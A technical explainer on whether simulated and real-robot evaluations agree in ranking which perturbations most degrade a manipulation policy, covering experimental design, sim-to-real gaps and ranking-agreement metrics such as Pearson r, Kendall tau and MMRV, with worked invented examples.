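# Do simulated and real-robot tests agree on which perturbations hurt a manipulation policy most?

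## What a sensitivity ranking is and what agreement would show

Robot manipulation means handling objects, such as picking up a can, opening a drawer or folding a towel. In much current work, a learned program called a policy controls the arm. At each step, the policy takes the latest camera images, often with a written instruction such as "put carrot on plate", and outputs the next movement of the arm and gripper. Most such policies learn by imitation. People steer a robot through the task hundreds or thousands of times, and the policy learns to reproduce their movements from the images. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a general-purpose policy made by training a pretrained vision-language model on large robot datasets so that it can attempt many tasks.

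Researchers usually measure a policy by its success rate over many trials. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) defines a task as a distribution of starting states (where the objects and the arm may be), an instruction, and a success function that returns 1 if the attempt accomplished the task and 0 if it did not. The success rate is the average of these values, so 14 successes in 20 trials make 70%. In simulation, a few lines of code can compute the success function from the exact positions of the objects. On a real robot, a person usually watches and decides. Some groups prefer a graded score. For example, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, score each attempt on a continuous scale, for instance from 0 to 10.

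A success rate can't be interpreted without knowing the test conditions. The nominal condition is the unperturbed setup, which is usually close to the one in the training data. A perturbation changes the scene at test time but not the task, and a perturbation factor is a family of such changes. For example, switching off a lamp and fitting a coloured bulb are both perturbations of the lighting factor.

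Five factors come up again and again; Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, propose much the same list. Lighting changes when someone turns off the room light. Colour or texture changes when a tablecloth covers the bare table, or a red mug takes the place of a blue one. Distractors are objects the task does not involve, such as fruit lying next to the mug. Object pose changes when the mug stands 10 cm further left than usual, and camera pose changes when someone knocks the tripod. Object pose differs from the rest in kind, because the arm now has to make a different movement, whereas under a new light the old movement would still work if the policy produced it. (Clutter can do the same when it blocks the arm's path.)

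Testers normally change one factor at a time. *RoboSnap* (2026), a method for building simulated copies of real scenes, does this on a real robot so that any fall in performance has one identifiable source. However, such tests miss combinations, such as a kitchen that is both dim and cluttered. How much that matters seems to depend on how many factors change. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) found in simulation that 16 of 21 pairs of factors did about as much harm as the worse factor of the pair did alone. *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) measured drops of at least 75% when all factors changed together, compared with 30–50% for single factors.

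### From success rate to ranking

A policy's sensitivity to a factor f is p_f − p₀, where p₀ is its success rate in the nominal condition and p_f is its success rate with f changed. The sensitivity is negative when the change hurts. If a test uses several values of a factor, such as two different lamps, the usual practice is to average over them. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) averages over two variations per factor. Xie and colleagues use p₀ − p_f instead and call it the generalization gap. The sensitivity ranking orders the factors by how much each lowers the success rate, worst first.

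Here is an invented policy with three factors. The last two columns give the sensitivity under two different assumptions about the nominal rate.

| Condition | Success rate | Change if nominal is 80% | Change if nominal is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimmer light | 74% | −6 | +4 |
| Distractors | 60% | −20 | −10 |
| Moved camera | 35% | −45 | −35 |

The sensitivities change by ten points, and dimmer light even goes from slightly hurting to slightly helping, but the order stays the same because the nominal rate cancels: (p_f − p₀) − (p_g − p₀) = p_f − p_g. For one policy on a fixed set of tasks, the sensitivity ranking is the order of the perturbed success rates, lowest first. Dividing every drop by the same p₀ to get a percentage change does not change the order either. Trials in the nominal condition therefore add nothing to the ranking, but a team still needs them to find out whether the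 policy can do the task at all and whether the worst factor lowers success by forty points or two.

The nominal rate no longer cancels out when some factors apply to only some tasks. Suppose a policy opens a drawer in 90% of trials and puts a wine bottle in a rack in 50%, an average of 70%. Dim light lowers these to 80% and 40%, an average of 60%. A new rack colour can affect only the bottle task, where it lowers the rate from 50% to 45%. The rack colour lowers success by 5 points and dim light by 10, yet the rack colour looks much worse if we compare the raw rates of 45% and 60%. Pumacay and colleagues have this problem in their benchmark, and they compare each factor only with the nominal rate on the tasks to which it applies. This corrects the baseline, but the two drops still come from different sets of tasks. A stricter comparison would use only the tasks that the factors share. Averaging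 percentage changes task by task also makes the result depend on the nominal rates, because the same loss in points then counts for more on a task with a low nominal rate.

Comparisons between policies are the other exception, since each policy has its own p₀. If moving the camera cuts policy A's success rate from 90% to 60% and policy B's from 50% to 45%, B is far less sensitive, but A is still the better choice after the move. Weak policies also have little room to fall. In *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), the best of five general-purpose policies succeeded 28.0% of the time on 120 simulated tasks, and the weakest succeeded 3.4% of the time. A policy at 3.4% can lose at most 3.4 points, so it will look robust to every factor, and its ranking will be mostly noise.

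A ranking also depends on how large each change was. When Xie and colleagues varied the simulated camera pose over a wider range, the gap grew. A finding that "camera pose hurts more than lighting" always compares a particular camera shift with a particular lighting change, which is one reason it takes so much care to match perturbations between simulation and the real robot.

### Three claims about a simulator

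When people say a simulator "agrees with reality", they may mean any of three things. The first is that it predicts the success rate itself, so that 62% on the robot is about 62% in simulation. The second is policy-ranking agreement, where if policy A beats policy B on the robot, it also does so in simulation. The third is factor-ranking agreement, where the factors that hurt a given policy most in simulation also hurt it most on the robot. If the success rates matched exactly, both rankings would match too. Real simulators match them only approximately, so one kind of agreement can hold without the others. The numbers below, also invented, compare one real robot with three simulators.

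| Success rate (%) | Real robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y | Simulator Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A, nominal | 62 | 59 | 30 | 25 |
| Policy B, nominal | 58 | 61 | 20 | 35 |
| Policy A, dimmer light | 55 | 50 | 8 | 20 |
| Policy A, distractors | 52 | 52 | 15 | 14 |
| Policy A, moved camera | 48 | 53 | 22 | 6 |

Simulator X's rates are all within five points of the real ones, but it ranks policy B above A and reverses the order of the factors because the real differences are smaller than its errors. Simulator Y gets both the rates and the factors badly wrong, perhaps because its dim light is far darker than the real one, but it ranks the better policy first. Simulator Z gets the rates wrong and ranks the wrong policy first, which could happen if rendered images hurt A more than B. For policy A, though, it ranks the moved camera as most harmful, then the distractors, then the light,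 which matches the order on the real robot. Z is therefore the best of the three for deciding what to fix in policy A, even though it is poor on the other two criteria.

The literature separates these claims, though not always explicitly. Li and colleagues state that they mainly aim to rank policies in the right order, not to reproduce real behaviour one-to-one, and they test sensitivity to changed scenes as a separate question. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes ranking factors by the damage they do from predicting absolute performance under each. The ranking guides data collection, and the absolute figures show where the policy is good enough to deploy. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) used a learned video model in place of a physics simulator. The model ordered both policies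 and factors well, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

Headline figures mostly concern policies. *Toward Visually Realistic Simulation* (2026), for instance, reports an average Pearson r of 0.92 between simulated and real performance across different policies (1 would be a perfect straight-line fit). That correlation is useful for choosing between policies, but it isn't evidence about which factors hurt a policy most, and simulator Y shows why one can't be inferred from the other.

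### What a team does with the ranking

A sensitivity ranking is mainly useful for deciding which data to collect next. Demonstrations take human hours, and Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, point out that a policy already robust to camera pose gains little from more demonstrations with moved cameras, while varying the table height might help a great deal. Majumdar and colleagues used edited images to predict the three conditions in which a policy would do worst, then retrained it with extra data from those conditions. Success rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions and two- to fivefold in conditions for which they had collected no extra data, so part of the gain probably came from more varied data in general rather than from picking the right three.

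A sensitivity ranking can help decide which demonstrations to collect, but giving them all to the top-ranked factor is not always best. A factor can hurt a lot and still respond slowly to more data. Zha and colleagues tested giving every new demonstration to the factor with the lowest success rate. Over five simulated tasks with 100 extra demonstrations, this reached 58.5% on average, against 55.4% for an equal split among the factors. Their own method reached 66.9%. It estimates how fast performance improves as data on each factor accumulates, and gives the new demonstrations to the factors where improvement is fastest.

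A sensitivity ranking also helps decide which robot tests to run first, and guessing is a poor substitute for one. Majumdar and colleagues describe a pick-and-place policy trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut its success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing unusually close made almost no difference. One might have expected the reverse, because the objects' positions on the table had varied in training. Rankings also differ between policies. Liao and colleagues sum up earlier benchmarks as finding general-purpose policies more sensitive to camera viewpoint and starting positions than to lighting, whereas Pumacay and colleagues, testing mostly smaller policies, count lighting among the three most damaging factors. Each new policy therefore needs its own ranking, and arguably so does each retrained version.

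That takes a lot of time on hardware. In the evaluation loop that *AutoEval* (2025) describes, every trial needs a valid starting state, a run of the policy, a verdict and a reset of the scene. Some systems now automate parts of this, but *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) reports that a person still prepares the scene before each run in established real-robot benchmarks. On a well-organised rig, *RoboDojo* (2026) completed 180 physical trials in 202 minutes, including resets, or a little over a minute each. A modest ranking for one policy on one task might test five factors at two values each, with 20 trials per value plus 20 nominal trials. At that pace it would take about four hours, not counting the time to change lamps, tablecloths and camera mounts. Liao and colleagues report that typical evaluations run fewer than 15 trials per task, and Xie and colleagues, after 1,440 real trials, named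 the number of experiments as the obstacle to a wider study.

Simulated trials don't require anyone to reset the scene by hand, and a team can run many copies of the simulation at once. Li and colleagues report that a single copy on a consumer graphics card runs about seven times as fast as real evaluation. Zha and colleagues could run roughly 4,000 trials per policy in simulation and about 15 on the robot. Most of the effort goes into setting up the simulator. Majumdar and colleagues warn that building an accurate simulator of a new environment, for policies that work from camera images, can take months of human work. This is a reason to ask how closely a simulator must match the real environment for its ranking of factors to be useful.

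## Setting up the same perturbation in simulation and on the robot

How closely the simulator must match the real setup depends on which policy runs in simulation and which runs on the robot, so a team should choose the policies before buying lamps or tablecloths to create the perturbations.

### Which policy runs on each side

The most direct design takes one policy trained on real demonstrations and runs it both on the robot and in a simulator. Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common robot setups, for this purpose. Because the policy is identical in both places, if lighting hurts it more in simulation than on the robot, the cause must be the environment or chance. However, the policy has trained only on real camera images, so it may do poorly on simulated ones. Octo-Base, an open general-purpose policy, scored 0% in SIMPLER when the simulated arm had its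 stock colours, and 29.3% with one set of colours tuned to look like the real arm. If a policy scores 0% before any perturbation is applied, its score can't drop further, so the perturbations can't be ranked by how much they hurt it.

Another design trains two policies with the same architecture, one on simulated demonstrations and tested in simulation, the other on real demonstrations and tested on the robot. Pumacay and colleagues did this for the real-robot part of THE COLOSSEUM. Each policy gets the kind of image it trained on, so a plain-looking simulator does less harm. The design can show whether a way of building policies tends to produce the same weaknesses wherever the data comes from. It can't show whether the simulator predicts the behaviour of a particular policy, because the two policies have different weights. Their demonstrations may also differ in number, camera angle and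 how much the objects moved, so if the two rankings disagree, the design can't show whether the simulator or the training is responsible.

Results from *RoboSnap* suggest how much the training data matters, although they come from the real robot only. One version of π0.5, a VLA, received extra training on real demonstrations of ten tasks, and a second on a mix of 60% real and 40% simulated data. Moving the camera cut the first version's average success from 32.7% to 13.3%, but the second's only from 41.7% to 31.7%. The six factors ranked the same for both versions, with a changed starting position of the arm hurting most, followed by camera pose, object pose, table texture, lighting and background objects. That is mildly encouraging for the two-policy design, but both versions started from the same pretrained weights and shared most of their task data, so they had much more in common than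 two policies trained separately, one on simulated and one on real demonstrations.

The remaining option is to train a policy in simulation and run the same weights in simulation and on the robot. This also isolates the environment, but now the real images are the unfamiliar ones. *Proprioception-Anchored Cross-Modal Pretraining for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Contact-Rich Assembly* (2026) provides an example of the real half of such a test, running several simulation-trained policies on a gear-meshing task with 20 robot trials per condition. The Pose-Based PPO baseline fell from 90% to 10% when the camera moved 2 cm sideways, and AugInsert, another baseline, fell from 90% to 50% under changed lighting. A factor comparison would set these drops beside those caused by the same changes in the simulator. The design suits teams that already train in simulation. Its results may not carry over to policies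 trained on real data, because developers often randomize lighting and textures during simulated training, which makes the policy more robust to some of the factors under test.

Only the first design directly shows what will break an existing policy trained on real data.

### Matching by type or by instance

Matching by type means making a change with the same description, such as "a darker room", in simulation and in the real world, without checking that the two rooms are equally dark. Matching by instance means reproducing one particular change in the simulator, for example by measuring a real lamp's position and brightness or scanning a real tablecloth. *SimFoundry* (2026), a system that builds simulated scenes from video, makes a similar distinction for whole scenes. Its "digital twins" strictly replicate the shapes and layout of a real scene, while its "digital cousins" keep what the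 objects are and how a robot can use them without modelling the scene itself.

Type matching is easier, and it is enough for a general question, such as whether a policy is usually more fragile to camera changes than to lighting changes. But it needs several examples of each type both in simulation and on the robot, because changes of the same type can have very different effects. On the real robot, Li and colleagues found that new patterned table textures lowered success by 25% on average and new solid colours by 4%. If the simulator tests used stripes and the robot tests used a plain grey cloth, the two rankings could disagree about table texture even if the simulator were perfect. Instance matching avoids this problem, but the result applies only to the cloth tested.

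Two perturbations with the same name can also test different things. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five VLAs in three simulators and on a real robot. In REALM, one of the simulators, the "layout" perturbation originally moved or replaced the other objects but left the target where it was, so a policy that had memorised one movement could pass. The team therefore changed the perturbation to move the target.

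The simulated object may only need to match the real one loosely when the aim is to compare policies. The same study replaced a banana in REALM with corn, a zucchini, a hotdog, a carrot and a cucumber, and briefly retrained the policies on each. Success rates changed, but the ranking of the policies didn't. The test did not cover the ranking of the perturbation factors.

What can go wrong is different for each factor.

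**Lighting.** Simulators let researchers set lighting numerically. *Action-to-Action Flow Matching* (2026), for instance, varies the brightness, shifts the colour temperature between 2,500 and 6,500 kelvin (roughly from a warm household bulb to daylight), tilts the ceiling lights by up to 15 degrees and moves smaller lamps by up to half a metre. Physical tests tend to be simpler. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) adds a bulb above and in front of the robot, which casts new shadows across the workspace, and dims the usual lights in a separate condition.

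Lighting changes are easy to mismatch between simulation and the real robot. Making a simulated light bluer changes the colour but not the shadows, while adding a real bulb changes the shadows, colour and overall exposure together. Many real cameras also adjust their exposure automatically, which cancels part of the dimming and adds image noise, and a renderer may do neither. *RoboLab* changed the light intensity 500-fold in simulation and still reported 90–100% success on two basic tasks. The policies may have been robust, but it is hard to translate a 500-fold change into something a person could do in a room. If the team locks the camera's exposure and white balance and photographs the empty table under each light, it can tune the simulated lamps to match the photographs.

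Teams usually reproduce a simulated change in colour or texture on the real robot with a cloth. *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (2026) made its simulated table textures from images of textiles and patterns, and on the real robot used textiles large enough to fill the view of both the fixed camera and the gripper camera. The common mistake is to pick a colour from the simulator's palette and then buy a cloth or printed sheet that looks similar. The room light, the material's sheen and the camera's colour processing all alter the colour before it reaches the policy. Using a photograph of the actual cloth as the simulated texture helps, provided the team accounts for the room light already in the photograph, since the renderer will light it again. A real cloth can also wrinkle or slip, which adds a small physical perturbation.

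**Distractors.** The same study drew simulated distractors from a fixed set (a Coke can, a bottle, cereal, bread and a lemon), each with a 50% chance of appearing. It placed them to minimise collisions with the arm, though some could still happen. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training* put a red book and a multicoloured toy tower well inside the real working area and moved them between trials. If clutter is in the arm's path on the real table but not in simulation, both tests measure whether it confuses the policy, but only the real one measures whether the arm gets stuck. Using the same objects in the same places fixes most of this. Logging every contact between the arm and a distractor also helps, because the team can then count those failures separately.

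**Object pose.** A simulator can draw object positions from a continuous range. *RoboLab* samples them uniformly within 10, 20 or 30 cm of the usual spot. In real tests, a person places the object at a limited number of marks. Li and colleagues' real can-picking test used 25 grid positions and three orientations, a generous 75 trials. If the simulated average includes corners that the real marks leave out, pose will look more damaging in simulation. The simplest remedy is to run the simulator at the marked positions. *DREAM* (2026) used matching object positions and identical success criteria in simulation and on the robot. Verma, Cilio and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation*, took starting positions from the first camera frame of one real trial and shifted each object by up to 1 cm in every simulated trial. They note that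 real placements varied more.

**Camera pose.** Testers have to specify which camera they move and how far. In *RoboLab*, successful runs mostly needed the wrist camera to stay close to its usual pose, whereas the policies tolerated larger moves of the external camera. *Action-to-Action Flow Matching* moves the simulated camera by up to 20 cm, ten times the shift that ruined Pose-Based PPO on the gear task. A simulated camera moves exactly as specified, but a person moving a tripod also turns the camera slightly, so the team should calibrate the real camera after the move and enter the measured pose in the simulator.

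Such errors are hard to spot afterwards. Before comparing runs, Verma and colleagues used an automatic check to look for differences in nine settings. It rejected six complete sets of simulated trials because the camera was at the wrong height, an error that was not apparent from the scores.

### Closing the gaps before perturbing anything

The simulator differs from the real setup even in the nominal condition. The visual gap is the difference between rendered and real images, and the control gap is the difference between how the simulated and real arms move given the same commands. Any gap that remains adds an unrecorded perturbation to every simulated trial.

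This would not affect the ranking if the gap lowered success by the same number of points in every condition. But perturbations don't generally add up like that, as Xie and colleagues found when they tested pairs of factors. Suppose a gap and a factor together also do only as much harm as the worse of the two. Take the invented policy from earlier, which succeeds 80% of the time in the nominal condition, 74% in dimmer light, 60% with distractors and 35% with a moved camera. If the visual gap alone lowers its nominal success to 55%, then in simulation it will succeed about 55% of the time in the nominal condition, in dimmer light and with distractors, and 35% with the moved camera. The camera is still the worst factor, but the other two look harmless and their order is down to chance, even though distractors lower success by 20 points on the real robot.

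A gap between simulation and the real setup can also make a factor look more harmful than it is. A policy might find its gripper in the image partly by the arm's colour and partly by its contrast with the table. If the rendered arm has the wrong colour, a new tablecloth that removes the contrast takes away the only cue left.

#### The visual gap

Li and colleagues narrowed the visual gap in two steps. They first put a real background behind the simulated robot and objects, which they call "green-screening". They took the first frame of a real evaluation video and erased the robot and the movable objects with an image-editing tool, leaving an empty scene. A program then kept the simulated pixels for the arm and the objects, which the simulator can identify, and used the edited photograph everywhere else.

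The second step is texture matching. They cut the object out of a real photograph, lined up its 3D model with the cut-out, and projected the photograph's colours onto the model. For the arm, they copied colours from real images by hand. Because the arm's apparent colour changes as it moves, they made several tuned versions for one of the two robots and averaged the results.

They then switched these steps on and off for a drawer-opening and drawer-closing task with three policies. The success gap in the table is the difference between real and simulated success rates. MMRV, or mean maximum rank violation, measures how badly the simulator misorders the policies, weighting each error by the difference between the misordered policies' real success rates. An MMRV of zero means the simulator ranks the policies in the same order as the real robot.

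| Background overlay | Drawer texture matched | Arm colours matched | MMRV | Success gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.087 | 0.272 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.087 | 0.266 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.087 | 0.272 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.087 | 0.328 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.087 | 0.198 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.142 | 0.253 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.050 | 0.136 |

Only the full combination of matched parts improved the ordering, and the overlay with a matched drawer but an unmatched arm made it worse. Li and colleagues suspect that inconsistency between parts of the image is itself harmful, which would mean that a partial match can be worse than none. The evidence is thin, however. MMRV changes only when the ranking of the policies changes, and three policies allow few rankings, which is probably why 0.087 appears five times. The success gap is more informative here, and by that measure the overlay alone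 helped somewhat.

They also tried varying the backgrounds, lighting, distractors and table textures widely and averaging the results over all the versions. Across three groups of tasks, this gave an average Pearson r of 0.778 between simulated and real success, compared with 0.924 for the matched images.

The overlay makes the perturbations harder to simulate. The background is a still photograph, so it doesn't darken when the tester dims the simulated lamp or shift when the camera moves, and it has no shadows from the simulated objects. To rank the effects of lighting, texture and camera changes, Li and colleagues used the fully rendered scenes from the averaging approach rather than the setup that had worked best for ranking policies.

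#### The control gap

System identification means adjusting a model's parameters until it reproduces recorded behaviour. Li and colleagues took recorded real demonstrations and replayed the same commands in the simulator without any feedback from the policy. At each of T time steps they compared the real gripper position x and orientation R with the simulated x′ and R′:

- position loss = (1/T) Σ ‖x − x′‖
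- rotation loss = (1/T) Σ arcsin(‖R − R′‖ / 2√2)

The position loss is the average distance between the two grippers, and the rotation loss is half the average angle between them. A search program then tries different values for the simulated joints' stiffness (how hard they pull towards the commanded position) and damping (how much they resist moving). It keeps the values with the lowest total loss and searches again in a narrower range, for three rounds. When the simulated arm replayed a successful demonstration, it missed the can before this tuning and picked it up afterwards.

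To check whether the tuning mattered, Li and colleagues deliberately mistuned the joints. With the tuned values, the total loss was 0.131 and the MMRV on the can-picking task was 0.031. Two mistuned settings, with losses of 0.267 and 0.432, raised the MMRV to 0.070 and 0.100. The ordering got worse as tracking got worse, but three settings on one task are too few to show how much tracking error is tolerable.

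Friction and mass seem to matter less for comparing policies. Varying the can's mass and the friction of the gripper's fingers and cabinet joints changed success rates by up to 15%, but simulated and real results still agreed well on which policies were better. These variations may matter more for ranking perturbations, because 15% is as large as the effect of many perturbations. It is reasonable to expect the same fixes to help rank perturbations, but all of these ablations measured only the ranking of policies.

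### Building the scene from photographs or video

Recent work replaces the pasted background with a 3D reconstruction, usually made with Gaussian splatting. This method represents a scene as many small coloured blobs and adjusts them until their rendered images match the photographs. It can then render the scene from new viewpoints.

In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reconstruct a scene from a two-to-five-minute video, using a printed calibration board in the scene to recover its true size. A program turns the video into blobs for rendering images and a surface mesh for simulating physics, usually in less than 30 minutes on a good graphics card. They scan the robot separately and attach its blobs to the joints so they move with the arm. A generative model makes the objects from a few photographs. Unlike an overlay, the reconstruction can handle a wrist camera, which most general-purpose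 policies use. The average Pearson r between simulated and real success was 0.9 across policies.

*RoboSnap* reconstructs a scene in simulation from one photograph. It separates the objects and the table, which need physics, from the surroundings, which only need to look right. It then builds a mesh of each object and estimates its position. Because independent estimates leave objects floating or stuck inside each other, it alternates between correcting overlaps and letting the objects settle under gravity. This reduced the share of objects that collided when the scene loaded from 30% to under 3%. When the team replayed recorded robot movements in five reconstructed scenes, all five worked, compared with two of five for an earlier single-image method.

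*RoboSnap* reports a correlation of r = 0.887 between simulated and real success rates, but across ten tasks rather than across policies or perturbation factors. The simulated scene is built from a single photograph, which limits which perturbations make sense. A generative model fills in whatever the camera could not see, so a large camera move in simulation shows the policy surroundings that don't exist in the real room.

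Verma and colleagues tested whether a better reconstruction gives better agreement by building the same two-armed robot station twice in simulation. Both versions used the same photographs and video. The default version followed an open-source recipe based on *PolaRiS*, with object sizes judged by eye and the simulator's standard friction and density. Its collision shapes filled in the hollow of a bowl and the inside of a mug. The other version used measured sizes, estimated masses and friction, and more accurate collision shapes. Two policies ran five tasks in each version, and an outside evaluator graded the real trials. With the better version, the average error of the simulated score fell from 17.5 to 7.0 percentage points. Pearson r rose from 0.51 to 0.90, but with only ten pairs of task and policy, Verma and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the two correlations. They made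 all the improvements together, so the study doesn't show which one helped. Their employer built the better pipeline and paid for the real trials.

Other reconstructions have also ranked policies well. *DREAM* ranked three policies correctly on both of its tasks, with r of 0.98 and 0.99, but underestimated their success rates. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) picked the better of two policies in eight of nine scene-task combinations.

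### Adapting the policy to the simulator

A team can give the policy a little training in the simulator to get it used to rendered images, instead of making the simulator look more like the real world. Jain and colleagues do this with a small set of simulated demonstrations that need not come from the target scene or task, so that the policy adjusts to the look of the images without learning the test scene or task.

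*A Practical Recipe* measured what this does to factor sensitivity. It grouped the perturbations into four factors: vision (blur, contrast and light colour), layout (where the objects are), language (a reworded instruction) and unseen objects. For each policy, it rescaled the results so that the least harmful factor scored 0 and the most harmful 1, and then averaged over the five policies. Before any adaptation, the three simulators gave these profiles:

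| | Real robot | REALM | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.540 |
| Layout | 0.679 | 0.644 | 1.000 | 0.670 |
| Language | 0.241 | 0.473 | 0.031 | 0.340 |
| Unseen objects | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.297 | not tested |

REALM put the four factors in the real order. VLA-Arena made layout the worst factor for every policy, when on the robot it was unseen objects for every policy. SIMPLER made visual changes look far more harmful than they were, which is what one might expect if its images were already hard for these policies. (SIMPLER's values cover three factors, so they don't line up exactly with the real robot's.)

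The team then briefly trained each policy further on a few simulated demonstrations per task, collected in REALM. The Pearson r between simulated and real sensitivities rose from 0.875 to 0.970, and the average error on the 0-to-1 scale fell from 0.110 to 0.041. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the simulator still ranked the policies reasonably well, but simulated and real sensitivities agreed less than they had before the extra training, probably because the policies had started to memorise the simulated tasks and responded less to changes such as a reworded instruction.

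The numbers are less reliable than they look. The real-robot tests had five trials for each combination of policy, task and factor. The rescaling also gives every policy one 0 and one 1, so a simulator that gets only the best and worst factors right will already correlate well. Vision was a single factor, so the result doesn't show whether a simulator ranks lighting, colour and camera pose correctly.

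Adapting the policy also complicates the choice of design. The study compared the adapted policies' simulated results with real-robot results, but it doesn't state whether the robot also ran the adapted weights. If the robot ran the original weights, the simulated and real tests used different weights, and part of the improved agreement may come from changing the policy rather than from a simulator that better reflects the original policy. A team that adapts its policy should also run the adapted version on the robot, at least in the nominal condition and under the two or three worst factors.

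## Measuring agreement between two rankings

After a matched test, a team has two success rates for each factor, one from the robot and one from the simulator. With five factors, it can and should compare the two lists by eye. Published studies usually reduce the comparison to one number, but the common metrics measure such different things that they can rank the same simulators in opposite orders.

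The success rates below are invented and are for one policy on a fixed set of tasks. On the robot, the policy succeeds 80% of the time in the nominal condition.

| Success rate (%) | Real robot | Simulator U | Simulator V | Simulator W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimmer light | 76 | 60 | 66 | 70 |
| Distractors | 70 | 66 | 62 | 20 |
| New tablecloth | 60 | 40 | 52 | 10 |
| Moved object | 50 | 45 | 28 | 5 |
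| Moved camera | 30 | 25 | 36 | 0 |

Compared with the real-robot ranking, Simulator U swaps lighting with distractors and the tablecloth with the moved object. Simulator V's only error is to reverse the two most harmful factors. Simulator W ranks every factor correctly, but its rates are far from the real ones.

In the formulas, R_i is the real success rate with factor i changed, S_i is the simulated one, and n is the number of factors. Because the nominal rate cancels here too, the six measures below give the same result for success rates as for sensitivities.

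### Six measures on one example

Pearson r measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

r = Σ (R_i − R̄)(S_i − S̄) / √( Σ (R_i − R̄)² × Σ (S_i − S̄)² )

R̄ and S̄ are the averages over the factors, which for simulator U are 57.2 and 47.2. For each factor, the numerator includes the product of its distances from the two averages. The dimmer light is 18.8 points above the real average and 12.8 above the simulated one, so it adds 240.6. The tablecloth is 2.8 above one average and 7.2 below the other, so it subtracts 20.2. The numerator is 1,080.8 and the denominator is 1,185.2, so r is 0.91. The moved camera accounts for 603.8 of the numerator, and without it r falls to 0.78. A single factor that ruins the policy both in simulation and on the real robot can produce a high r even when simulation gets the order of the other factors wrong.

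R², the square of r, is the share of the variation in one list that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. Here it is 0.83.

Spearman's correlation, ρ, is Pearson r computed on ranks. When there are no ties it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

where d_i is the difference between factor i's real and simulated rank. In simulator U, the camera is worst in both lists and each of the other four factors is one place off, so Σ d_i² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Five factors are few enough that luck matters. A random order scores 0.8 or better about one time in fifteen.

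Kendall's τ counts pairs of factors. If C pairs are in the same order in both lists and D pairs are in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Five factors make ten pairs. Simulator U orders eight correctly and two wrongly, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. *YUBI-Real2Sim* compares two policies at a time and uses a related measure, the share of comparisons in which the same policy wins in simulation and on the robot. For a single ranking without ties, τ is twice that share minus one.

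Top-k overlap only looks at the worst k factors in each list:

overlap = (number of factors among the worst k in both lists) / k

On the robot, the two most harmful perturbations are the moved camera and the moved object. In Simulator U, they are the moved camera and the tablecloth, so the overlap is 1 of 2. Picking two perturbations at random would give an average overlap of 0.8 of 2, and would match both one time in ten.

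MMRV weights each ordering mistake by the real difference involved. Li and colleagues defined it for policies, but factors can take the policies' place:

V(i, j) = |R_i − R_j| if simulation puts i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise

MMRV = (1/n) Σ_i max_j V(i, j)

To compute the MMRV, we take each factor, find the largest real difference among its pairs that simulation got wrong, and average these values over the factors. Simulator U gets the pair of the tablecloth and the moved object wrong. Their real rates are 60% and 50%, so each scores 0.10. The light and the distractors each score 0.06, and the camera scores 0. The sum is 0.32, and dividing by the five factors gives an MMRV of 0.064.

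| | Simulator U | Simulator V | Simulator W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson r | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| R² | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Spearman ρ | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Kendall τ | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Worst-two overlap | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| MMRV (lower is better) | 0.064 | 0.080 | 0 |

Pearson r ranks U first, V second and W third. Spearman and Kendall reverse that order. MMRV also ranks W first, but it places U above V because V's one mistake involves two factors that are 20 points apart on the robot.

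None of the six measures reflects the fact that simulator W's rates are on average 36 points too low. To capture this, *ReVeal* and others add an error in the original units. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which tests surgical-robot policies in a learned simulator, reports the mean bias error, (1/n) Σ (S_i − R_i). The mean absolute error averages |S_i − R_i| instead, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. For simulator U, the mean bias error is −10 points and the mean absolute error is 10 points. Unlike the other measures, these two errors depend on whether the team compares success rates or sensitivities. If U's nominal rate is 70% and the robot's is 80%, the sensitivities have a mean bias error of zero and a mean absolute error of 6.4 points.

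### The case for MMRV, and its blind spots

Li and colleagues objected to relying on Pearson r alone for two reasons. It measures only how well a straight line fits, so a simulator like W that gets the order right along a curve scores lower. It also doesn't account for the range of the real results. When the real rates are close together, small differences that may be noise can change r drastically. Suppose three factors have real success rates of 60%, 55% and 50%, from 20 trials each, and simulated rates of 58%, 54% and 50%. Then r is 1, but it would be −1 if two of the first factor's successes had been failures and two of the last factor's failures had been successes.

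Spearman's correlation uses only ranks, so it answers the first objection but not the second. A simulator whose only error was to swap the ranks of the light and distractor perturbations, which are six points apart on the robot, would have a correlation of 0.9, the same as simulator V. But its MMRV would be 0.024, compared with 0.080 for V.

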